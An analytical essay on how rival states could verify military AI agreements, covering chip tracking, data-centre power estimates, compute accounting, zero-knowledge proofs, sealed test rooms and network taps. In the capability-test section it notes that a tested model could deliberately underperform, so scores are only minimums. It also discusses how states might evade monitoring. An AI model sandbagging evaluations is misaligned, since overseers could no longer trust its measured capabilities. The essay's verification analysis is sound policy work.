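Some American sceptics think China is a bigger problem than the technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would enforce an agreement at home while the Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. As evidence, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They also think China is behind in leading models and chips, so it would gain from rules that slowed everyone else down. They would rather deny China chips, software and expertise than negotiate.

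Their article also calls meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible", because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. The authors say that Claude, a commercial AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage. The point about dual use is sound whoever wrote it, but it adds little to what Vaynman and Volpe had already argued from historical cases.

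Chinese public statements don't show what Beijing would do about verification. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for international cooperation on AI, including shared technology and a new world organization. Dodge and Hochberg read it as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. The agenda that 玉渊谭天 previewed for the November 2026 talks includes nothing that would require foreign inspectors at military sites, so it doesn't show whether China would admit them or deceive them.

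Verification would still be useful even if a state firmly intended to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that is more tempted to cheat needs closer monitoring, but good enough monitoring still deters it whatever its intentions. The verifier must also be willing to punish the violations it finds. Dodge and Hochberg rightly point out that other governments knew about Germany's violations and did too little.

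A refusal to admit inspectors is also weak evidence of cheating. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their open society already revealed more than the Soviet system did, so Moscow had more to lose from inspections. China may resist inspections for the same reason, just as Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

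The main reply to the sceptics is that negotiators can reduce the tradeoff. The INF Treaty is the best example. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and secret industrial processes. In the second round, Washington asked for access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

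Officials judged that this plan would reveal enough, though they knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, according to memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman. The tradeoff eased partly because the Soviet government had overestimated it.

This approach is a form of managed access, in which the host admits inspectors but controls what they see. States have also limited where inspectors may go and how many years inspections may continue. For AI, Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspecting one reveals less about the other. That would be easier for a new data centre than for software already installed in aircraft and command posts.

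Daley wants monitoring systems to collect only the data that answers the agreed question, a property he calls filterability. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, so it doesn't have to trust the inspectors' promises. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would withstand a hostile state. Zero-knowledge proofs are a more ambitious way to filter, because they show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Even with a perfect filter, a rival could still combine the answer with what its spies already know.

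Filtering also protects the prover's methods but not the answer itself. A strong state that wants its rival to know its strength could prove what its software can do without revealing how the software works. That would reduce the risk that proving an advantage destroys it. Filtering would help a state in Britain's position much less, because the answer is what that state needs to hide. If strong states could prove their strength safely, any state that declined to take part would look weak, so weaker states have a reason to oppose the method from the start.

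## The case for counting chips, power, weapons and factories

A state can copy and hide software easily, but software must run on chips, chips need electricity, and weapons need factories. Some analysts would therefore estimate a rival's strength by counting these physical things. A count also reveals less than an inspection of software, because a verifier can learn that a building holds 10,000 chips without learning what runs on them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states could check each other's AI work, calls compute one of the most promising places to do so, partly because AI systems are likely to depend on it more as they become more capable.

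A chip count limits how quickly a state could train a given kind of model, but only if the count is complete. If training the model takes three months on 100,000 chips, a state with 20,000 of the same chips needs at least fifteen months.

### Finding the chips

Counting can start at the factories that make chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A state could hide a data centre or spread one training run over many small ones, but it would still need chips, and very few factories can produce the leading types. Monitors could record the chips as they leave the factory and track where they go.

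Smuggling around US export controls shows that such records can miss many chips when buyers want to avoid them. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia.) The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total compute, and a count of only legal imports and domestic production would have missed it.

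A rough count can still settle some questions if the rival lacks an essential part. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as the processor can use it. Epoch AI calculates that even if the Chinese company Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An analyst who badly misjudged the smuggling could therefore still correctly predict which company will produce more.

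Satellite images can reveal many of the buildings that house the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and number of fans, multiply by the number of units, and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. This gives the site's IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

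The method can also produce large errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. A state could copy that design to hide a data centre, though Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Epoch's database covers about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and it relies partly on permits and company statements that a secretive government would not publish. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they would also face a rival trying to mislead them.

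A power meter would show how much electricity a site uses. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates power monitoring as ready for detecting large sites. But by itself, it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often it would raise a false alarm.

### From megawatts to chips at Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the IT power of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, second only to an Amazon site at New Carlisle. Converting that into a number of chips requires the power draw per chip, including the chip's share of the servers and network. A company filing quoted by Epoch AI gives over 400 megawatts for at least 220,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, or about 1.82 kilowatts each. At that rate, 946 megawatts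 would power roughly 520,000 chips.

Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which puts the number of chips between about 370,000 and 730,000. The power draw per chip is also somewhat uncertain, because both figures in the filing are minimums and the site uses more than one type of chip. Still, the range seems wider than it needs to be, since in June Epoch estimated about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the power supply.

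The same method works on a Chinese site if the comparison includes chips as well as power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Memphis site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Comparing power alone would overstate Horinger's relative capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Chip estimates also change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that the organization cut its count of Horinger's main chip type from 118,000 to 104,700 on 6 November.

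None of these figures shows how much of either site serves the armed forces. Epoch names three companies as users of Colossus 2: Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips. For some other sites, it does not know who the users are or how much they use, because companies often keep rental deals secret. If an army secretly rented 2 per cent of Colossus 2, it would have about 10,000 chips, and the cooling equipment and substation would look the same.

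Some important research needs even less hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the improved algorithms used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

### Accounting for chip time

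Closer checks need the rival's cooperation, starting with a declaration of its data centres, the chips in each and the main jobs they run. Inspectors could then visit and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, with security cameras to check that no chips leave between visits. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies. The delay limits how far the chip can be from each server, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies from somewhere else.

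Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Scher and Thiergart both propose auditing chip time to check what the chips have been used for, a method called compute accounting. The prover keeps a register of jobs. The verifier re-runs parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust, confirms how much computing they needed, and subtracts the confirmed time from the total available. The prover passes if the remaining time is too short for a violation.

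Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm 97 per cent of that, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A banned training run that takes 10 million chip-hours could not fit into one month's unexplained time, but it could be spread over five months. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unexplained time from month to month.

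Building a data centre that both rivals trust would be hard, so Scher and Thiergart also look for checks that don't involve re-running secret code. A promising one is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips have to exchange huge amounts of data to train a model together but much less to serve a finished one. A group of 128 chips with fast links inside it and slow links to the outside could answer users' questions efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. This would help enforce a ban on training, but it would not stop an army from using a model it already had.

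Baker and colleagues combine methods like these into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Security features could log the chips' activity from inside them. Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and espionage. Satellite images only supplement these layers.

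The protection comes from redundancy, so it depends on how independent the layers are. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the people who know about a secret project are loyal and lie well, and spies would probably struggle to penetrate such a project if it were small. If whistleblowing, interviews and spying all failed together, the three technical layers would miss about 12 per cent.

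The technical layers are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect rivals to be able to get around them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites one estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips. Software that classifies what a data centre is doing has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who was disguising the work.

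### Plan A and the missing 1.5 per cent

The most ambitious proposal for counting chips is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development together without trusting each other. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two countries would track the chips. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the large data centres that hold most of them. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering.

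The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Epoch's smuggling figures suggest that 98.5 per cent is optimistic. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled were about a third of China's compute, the total was about 2 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is only 30,000. Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips alone has a range of more than 1.3 million. Inspectors with both governments' help should do far better than outside researchers, and chips smuggled before 2026 will matter less as newer ones arrive. But customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, which inspectors would most need to find.

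Other critics object to the surveillance. Some compared the plan to a "global panopticon", a charge that *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects. Alexander makes a better argument in the earlier post, where he points out that very few companies design or make these chips and that governments already restrict their sale. The objection is stronger for military hardware, because chips inside drones and command posts cannot sit in an audited data centre. An agreement would have to either exempt those chips or give inspectors access to the armed forces.

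### Serial numbers on German tanks

Tanks are easier to count than software because someone has to build each one separately. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks and their parts. If a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and its enemy captures k of them at random, the highest captured number, m, is probably somewhat below the total. To allow for tanks numbered above m, the enemy adds the average number of missing tanks between one captured number and the next, m/k − 1, which gives an estimate of m + m/k − 1. If the highest number on five captured tanks is 120, the estimate is 120 + 24 − 1 = 143.

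*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), by Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, compares wartime estimates of German tank production with German records. For June 1940, the estimate from serial numbers was 169 tanks and the estimate from ordinary intelligence reports was 1,000, while the records showed 122. For June 1941, the serial-number estimate was 244 and the intelligence estimate was 1,550, while the records showed 271.

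This success depended on conditions that software does not meet. The manufacturers numbered parts in sequence, and each number belonged to one physical object. A targeting model can run in one drone or 10,000, and no copy carries a number that shows how many others exist. The method could still work for the drones themselves if an enemy captured enough of them, but a manufacturer can defeat it by numbering the drones at random. The method also works better during a war than before one, when governments most need to know whether to back down.

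### What an idle factory reveals

Serial numbers show what a state has already built. In a long war, the plants it could convert to making weapons also matter. Outsiders can observe several features that limit such a plant's output. Floor space, which satellites can measure, limits how many weapons it can assemble at once. Its machine tools limit how quickly it can make parts, and import records may show which tools it bought. The size of its workforce limits how many shifts it can run, and its power connection limits how many machines can run together. Its stocks of engines and explosives determine how long it can keep producing without new deliveries.

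A factory's output is limited by its scarcest input. Suppose that a plant has room to assemble 400 drones a day, machine tools to make parts for 250 and workers to finish 100, and that its suppliers can deliver 150 engines a day. It can make 100 drones a day now and 150 if it hires more workers, but any further increase requires more engines. An analyst who judged only by the size of the roof would overestimate the plant's current output by a factor of four.

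Flexible automated plants are harder to assess. A programmable machine tool can cut parts for cars one week and for missiles the next, so a plant's tools reveal less about what it will make. Such a plant also employs few people, so recruitment is a weaker warning sign, and it can switch to weapons without changing its floor space or power connection. Inputs with few civilian uses, such as military explosives and missile propellant, are probably a better guide. A government that bought far more of them than its current production needed might be preparing to convert its factories. But some plants are deliberately kept idle, such as the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, which was meant for large-scale production only if war threatened.

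British intelligence misjudged Germany's aircraft industry in the 1930s, when factories were much easier to understand than they are now. *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), by the historian Wesley Wark, describes errors in both directions. Early in German rearmament, the Air Ministry expected slow growth because it assumed that a thorough and efficient air force would not expand faster than it could train and organize, but Germany's did. Later in the decade, officials overestimated Germany, believing that its economy was fully organized for war and that its bombers could deliver a knockout blow against Britain. Better counts of factories would have helped with the first error, but both came largely from assumptions about how hard Germany would drive its industry and what it intended to do with the aircraft.

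### Checking what AI controls in a drone

A state might also want to know whether a particular weapon uses AI and what the AI can do without a human. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes opening only part of the weapon to inspection to reduce the political resistance that Harack and colleagues expect.

Suppose two states have agreed that only a human may order a drone to fire. The drone's owner makes the weapon-release system a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the code and hardware. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay secret in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume contain AI. They then trace where the release system gets its instructions. The drone passes only if every command to fire must come from a human operator through parts the inspectors have examined.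 A command that could come from a quarantine zone fails the drone, because an AI might have sent it.

Engineers could keep the zones apart by leaving out any physical connection between them or by adding a checkpoint, a small program that blocks unauthorized instructions. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass coordinates to the weapon system while blocking any order to fire. This could put into practice the promise of human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, but only for the final command. A system would still pass inspection if a human approved every target that an AI suggested.

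Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips as a less intrusive first check. If the release system has no AI chips and no connection to other systems, AI probably does not control it. The check is weakest for small drones, because an ordinary processor may be able to run their AI. To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved code and compare it at each visit, or install a device that regularly computes and transmits the hash.

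Most existing weapons would need redesigning before the scheme could work, because their systems are too closely connected to separate into zones. The added transparency could also help an enemy hack them. The scheme can establish who is able to give the order to fire, but it leaves out most of what a rival would need to know about the drone's strength, because the software that finds targets, avoids jamming and coordinates with other drones would normally remain in the quarantine zones.

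## The case for proving capability without revealing the model

A count of chips and drones leaves out the software that decides how well a weapon finds its targets. A third group of analysts thinks a state could prove what such software can do without showing it to anyone. A rival would learn, for example, whether a model can break into a well-defended network, but would not see the model's weights or the flaws it exploits. Inspectors used a crude version of this idea at Soviet missile bases, and physicists have since tried a much stricter version in the laboratory.

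### Neutrons at Soviet missile bases

The INF Treaty's neutron detector could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. American negotiators wanted this check because Moscow planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases, where a sealed canister could have hidden an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in the summer of 1989 and measured the fast neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and the readings became the benchmark for every later inspection.

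From then on, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister while their hosts watched and recorded the same data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and look inside.

They learned from the detector roughly how many warheads a missile carried, which Moscow had already declared, and little about how those warheads worked. The wide margin was probably acceptable because three warheads give off far more neutrons than one. Allowing even this measurement was a large concession at the time. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the missiles' nuclear components.

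### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need a stricter method, because inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning anything about its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. But the device records the secret, and both sides have to trust its electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a method that never records the secret.

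An example with marbles illustrates the idea. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number, which is 7. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. The remaining pair holds 412 marbles in each bucket. Alice empties one bag into each, and Bob counts 419 in both. He knows that the bags match, but he can't work out the 7 because he never saw the 412. If the bags held 7 and 9, Alice could hide the difference only with a pair of unequal buckets, and Bob would leave that pair unchecked one time in ten.

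In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers replaced the marbles with neutrons. Their method compares an inspected warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, perhaps because it came off a deployed missile. For example, an unobstructed neutron beam might leave 100 bubbles in a detector. The reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 60 bubbles at one spot and 75 at another, so the host secretly preloads the detectors for those spots with 40 and 25 bubbles respectively. After exposure behind a genuine warhead, both detectors show 100, as if no object had been there.

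If a fake adds 80 bubbles at the first spot, a detector preloaded with 40 will show 120. The host could try to hide this by preloading 20 instead. But the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the inspected object. If the inspector's choice is the opposite of what the host planned, the detectors show 80 for the reference warhead and 120 for the fake, which exposes the host. A fake therefore passes one round half the time and all five rounds one time in 32. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

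Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a metal hood. They used seven bubble detectors, which had no electronics that either side could tamper with. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the counts varied around the expected total of about 1,200 only as much as chance would predict, so the noise revealed nothing about the pattern. The method clearly detected three of four altered patterns. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a result that a genuine object would produce by chance 1.3 per cent of the time, so the researchers recommended a tighter criterion or more tests. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle.

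*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, 2015) identifies a problem that matters just as much for AI. If the inspector has no trusted reference, every object could match every other and all of them could be empty containers. The paper also shows that failures leak information. If the neutron source never switched on, for instance, the detectors would reveal the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. A host might also fail a test on purpose to keep its rivals uncertain.

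Comparing two AI models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because copies of a model are identical and a hash function quickly shows whether two files match. Finding a trusted reference is harder, because there is no obvious equivalent of a warhead taken off a deployed missile unless inspectors can read the software inside a weapon in service. A match shows only that two models are the same, so a rival still needs a test to learn how capable they are.

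### A capability test, step by step

Such a test is a capability attestation. The two states first agree on the kind of task, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the grading and the form of the result. The state being tested then commits to its model by giving the other state a hash of the weights. This fixes the model from that date, but it does not prove that the model is capable or that the armed forces use it.

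The verifier's questions should enter the test facility only after that, so that the prover cannot train the model on them. *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (Ben Harack, 2026) notes that the questions may themselves be secret, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. The verifier, too, can hand over a hash of its questions, which stops it from changing them later.

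Next, the prover loads the model into a secure evaluation environment, a sealed computer with no outside connection. The computer calculates the hash of the weights and compares it with the commitment. A match proves that this is the promised model only if the computer calculates and compares the hash correctly. The computer must also leak nothing to either side.

The computer then puts the questions to the model and records the answers. This proves that the committed model produced those answers under the agreed settings. It does not rule out deliberate underperformance, so the score is only a minimum. That suits a state that wants to show its strength, since it has no reason to fail on purpose, but a low score is poor evidence that a state is weak.

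Finally, the computer grades the answers and signs the score. The signature proves that the score came from that computer, as long as nobody has stolen its key. Very little information leaves the room, since a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits, while the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 1.6 trillion bits. Repeated tests would reveal more. A verifier that could send new questions every week might gradually learn what the model is bad at, so the two sides would need to limit the number of tests as well as how much information each one releases.

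A signed score can also be less precise than it looks. A model that answers 320 of 400 questions correctly scores 80 per cent, but another 400 questions of the same kind could have given 76 or 84. Two rivals with close scores would need thousands of questions to learn who was ahead.

The procedure works least well when a state's advantage is a specific flaw in its rival's defences. To test the claim directly, the rival would have to bring its own air-defence software into the room. The room could hide that software from the prover, just as it hides the model from the verifier, and the rival would learn that a flaw exists but not where it is. The rival could still search for the flaw or replace the whole system, so the prover would lose some of its advantage, though more slowly than if it had shown the flaw. A test on software that neither side uses would reveal less, but it would be weaker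 evidence about the rival's actual air defences.

### Trusted hardware

The cheapest way to run such a test is on chips that support confidential computing, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell. This commercial technology shields data from the machine's owner and attests to which program ran. The model runs on the chip as usual, so this approach can handle the largest models in use.

Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic. Each party had data it did not want the others to see. They inspected the test code together, ran it on the private data, and shared only the results. Harack thinks others could apply the approach at scale today.

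That judgement covers commercial models. The three organizations were cooperating, so the demonstration did not show how well the technology would withstand a government trying to break it. Harack himself thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions if the United States or China tried hard to defeat them, and he cites no trial between rival states. The method is therefore mature enough for companies and regulators but unproven between enemies. Whether enemies can trust each other's hardware is a separate dispute.

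For secrets of state, Harack would add a neutral data centre that both sides guard and inspect, as in the data-centre scheme by Harack and colleagues. The prover does its ordinary work on its own machines, which produce commitments as they run. Later it brings selected data to the neutral centre, where the commitments show whether the data are genuine and an agreed program checks them. Neither state has to let the other's inspectors read anything. But the centre would hold both states' secrets, so it would be one of the most attractive espionage targets in the world.

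### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared computer. The prover runs the model on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that the weights it committed to give a particular answer to a particular question. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, packaged such proofs into certificates that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score. Their questions were public, so a prover could train on them unless it had to commit to its model before the questions were chosen.

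The obstacle is the amount of computing the prover must do. An early system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters (weights). A later one, zkLLM, proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) in 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, reports both results.

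At that speed, a test of 1,000 short questions would take one chip about nine days, or 100 chips a little over two hours. Any government could afford that. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would need only ten times as much chip time per proof, though the measurements stop at 13 billion parameters. Long tasks are the main problem. An agent that plans a cyber operation might process a million tokens. Even if chip time rose only in proportion to length, proving one such task would take a chip four and a half days, and proving 1,000 would take more than 12 years.

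Some newer methods are faster but give up part of the secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an answer from a seven-billion-parameter model, whereas its own protocol commits to the whole calculation in under six milliseconds. But each of the protocol's proofs includes some of the model's weights, which would rule it out for a secret military system. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights hidden and saves time by proving each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, but the proof sizes it reports are for small models.

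*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The proof's size and the verifier's work stay constant as the model grows, but the prover's work does not. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) extended the idea to proofs of how a model was trained, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its proving times are estimates, calculated by adding separate measurements for each type of operation, and no complete training run was proved to obtain them.

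The proof may also apply to a slightly different model. These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, and Cankaya describes an exact match as an open problem. The difference in quality is tiny, so this matters little for a capability score, but more if the verifier wants to confirm that a particular answer came from a particular machine.

### Network taps and recomputation

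Cankaya's own plan is to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and check a random sample afterwards. A network tap copies the traffic, calculates hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic. Months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the data they came from. The prover gives the data to computers in a closed room inside its own data centre, which repeat the original calculation and compare the results. If the data don't match the hash, the prover fails the check.

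The system doesn't need any chip that both states trust. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the room unless the results from all of them agree. Glass fibres that split a beam of light let the prover see exactly what the verifier's equipment sends out. Cankaya prefers such parts because people can check them under a microscope, whereas researchers have sabotaged chips in ways that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal.

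Repeating a calculation takes far less computation than proving it mathematically, so the method should work for any model whose hardware fits in the room. To reproduce the result down to the last digit, the prover must log the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip was processing at once. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

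Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and time-stamp its trading traffic in Frankfurt. Some parts still need to be built, including a fixed-function version of the filter that would stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic. Nobody has tested the complete system against a hostile state. It is also more elaborate than a single capability test requires, since the states could run that test in the closed room without any taps. The taps are more useful for checking what a state does with its models the rest of the year.

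### What 5,000 random checks can find

Random checks are effective because the number needed does not depend on how much work the servers do. If a fraction p of the logged workloads break a rule and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1 per cent of workloads break a rule, that chance is about 63 per cent with 1,000 checks, 95 per cent with 3,000 and 99.3 per cent with 5,000.

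This assumes that checks never miss a violation in the material they examine. If the software in the closed room misses half of them, the chance of detection with 5,000 checks falls to about 92 per cent. Checks can also fail when neither state has cheated. If one in 10,000 fails for a technical reason, such as a flipped bit, 5,000 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 39 per cent of the time. Cankaya therefore wants the two states to agree in advance how they would investigate a mismatch, but leaves the details open.

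Sampling is also much better at finding routine cheating than rare, important acts. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1 per cent of those requests were forbidden, there would be 17 million forbidden requests a day. A cyberattack that needed only 1,000 requests would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of appearing among 5,000 checks. The verifier could improve its odds by sampling more from suspicious accounts or times, but it would first need some information about them.

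These figures apply only to declared machines. The verifier can't sample a data centre it doesn't know about, so the method depends on the chip counts that other analysts propose, and any errors in those counts carry over into its results. If smugglers have supplied a secret site with 30,000 chips, the verifier could find no violations at the declared sites and still know nothing about what runs at the secret one.

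### From the tested model to the fielded one

A signed score would give a rival reliable evidence about one file, but its value depends on whether that file is the one in service. Taps could show which model answers requests in a data centre, but a drone or a command post in the field has no tap. Inspectors could borrow from the INF procedure and choose weapons at random, then compare the hash of each weapon's software with that of the tested model. If 100 of 1,000 drones carried different software, checking 30 would find at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. But the prover would have to let inspectors handle weapons in service, and it could install new software the day after they left.

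The state might also have a better model that it hasn't presented for testing. This isn't a problem if the aim is to deter an attack, because proof that the state has at least a certain ability is enough, and a hidden better model only makes it stronger. But if the rival wants reassurance that the state is no stronger than it claims, testing the presented models can't provide that, however many tests are run. This gap is larger than the one left by empty containers in the Sandia critique, because a warhead has to be physically kept somewhere, while a second model can be a copy of the first with a few weeks of extra training.

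The tests may be the hardest thing to negotiate. A prover would pick tasks that its model does well, while a verifier would look for weaknesses or for tasks that resemble its own war plans, and would reveal what it fears by the tasks it chose. One compromise is for both sides to contribute to a large pool of tasks and draw the model's tests from it at random after the prover has committed to its weights. Random selection limits cheating over the tasks, as it does with the bubble detectors, but it cannot make the pool relevant to a real war. The states would also have to decide whether to test the model alone or with the tools and human operators it would have in service, since the same weights can perform very differently in the two cases.

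## The case for showing strength and sharing information without verification

Rivals that cannot agree on a test can still tell each other a good deal by parading new weapons, inviting foreign officers to exercises, publishing defence plans and talking to each other's officials, as governments have long done. A fourth group of analysts thinks military AI allows little more than this, at least for now, and some would avoid a treaty even if they could get one. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, recommends talks without a signed agreement and cites the naval treaty of 1922 as a warning. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty's restrictions.

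Without verification, a state that shows its strength chooses what its rival sees. The value of a display therefore depends on how hard it is to fake.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a signal is an easy-to-make statement of what a state intends, while an index is evidence that is too difficult to fake, or too closely tied to what the state is to be faked. Jervis was writing about how states would behave, but the distinction also applies to military strength.

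Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre give a good example of an index in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. They also discuss marking drones with paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how much each one does without a human. Such a marking would be only a signal, because an army can paint anything on a drone. Horowitz and Scharre accept that markings would be useful only if states had strong reasons to tell the truth.

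An announcement about military AI is a signal, because a weak state can make it as easily as a strong one. A benchmark score is little better if only the developer can run the model, but it becomes an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake, once outsiders can repeat the test. Releasing the model's weights lets a rival test the model on any task, but it also gives the rival the model.

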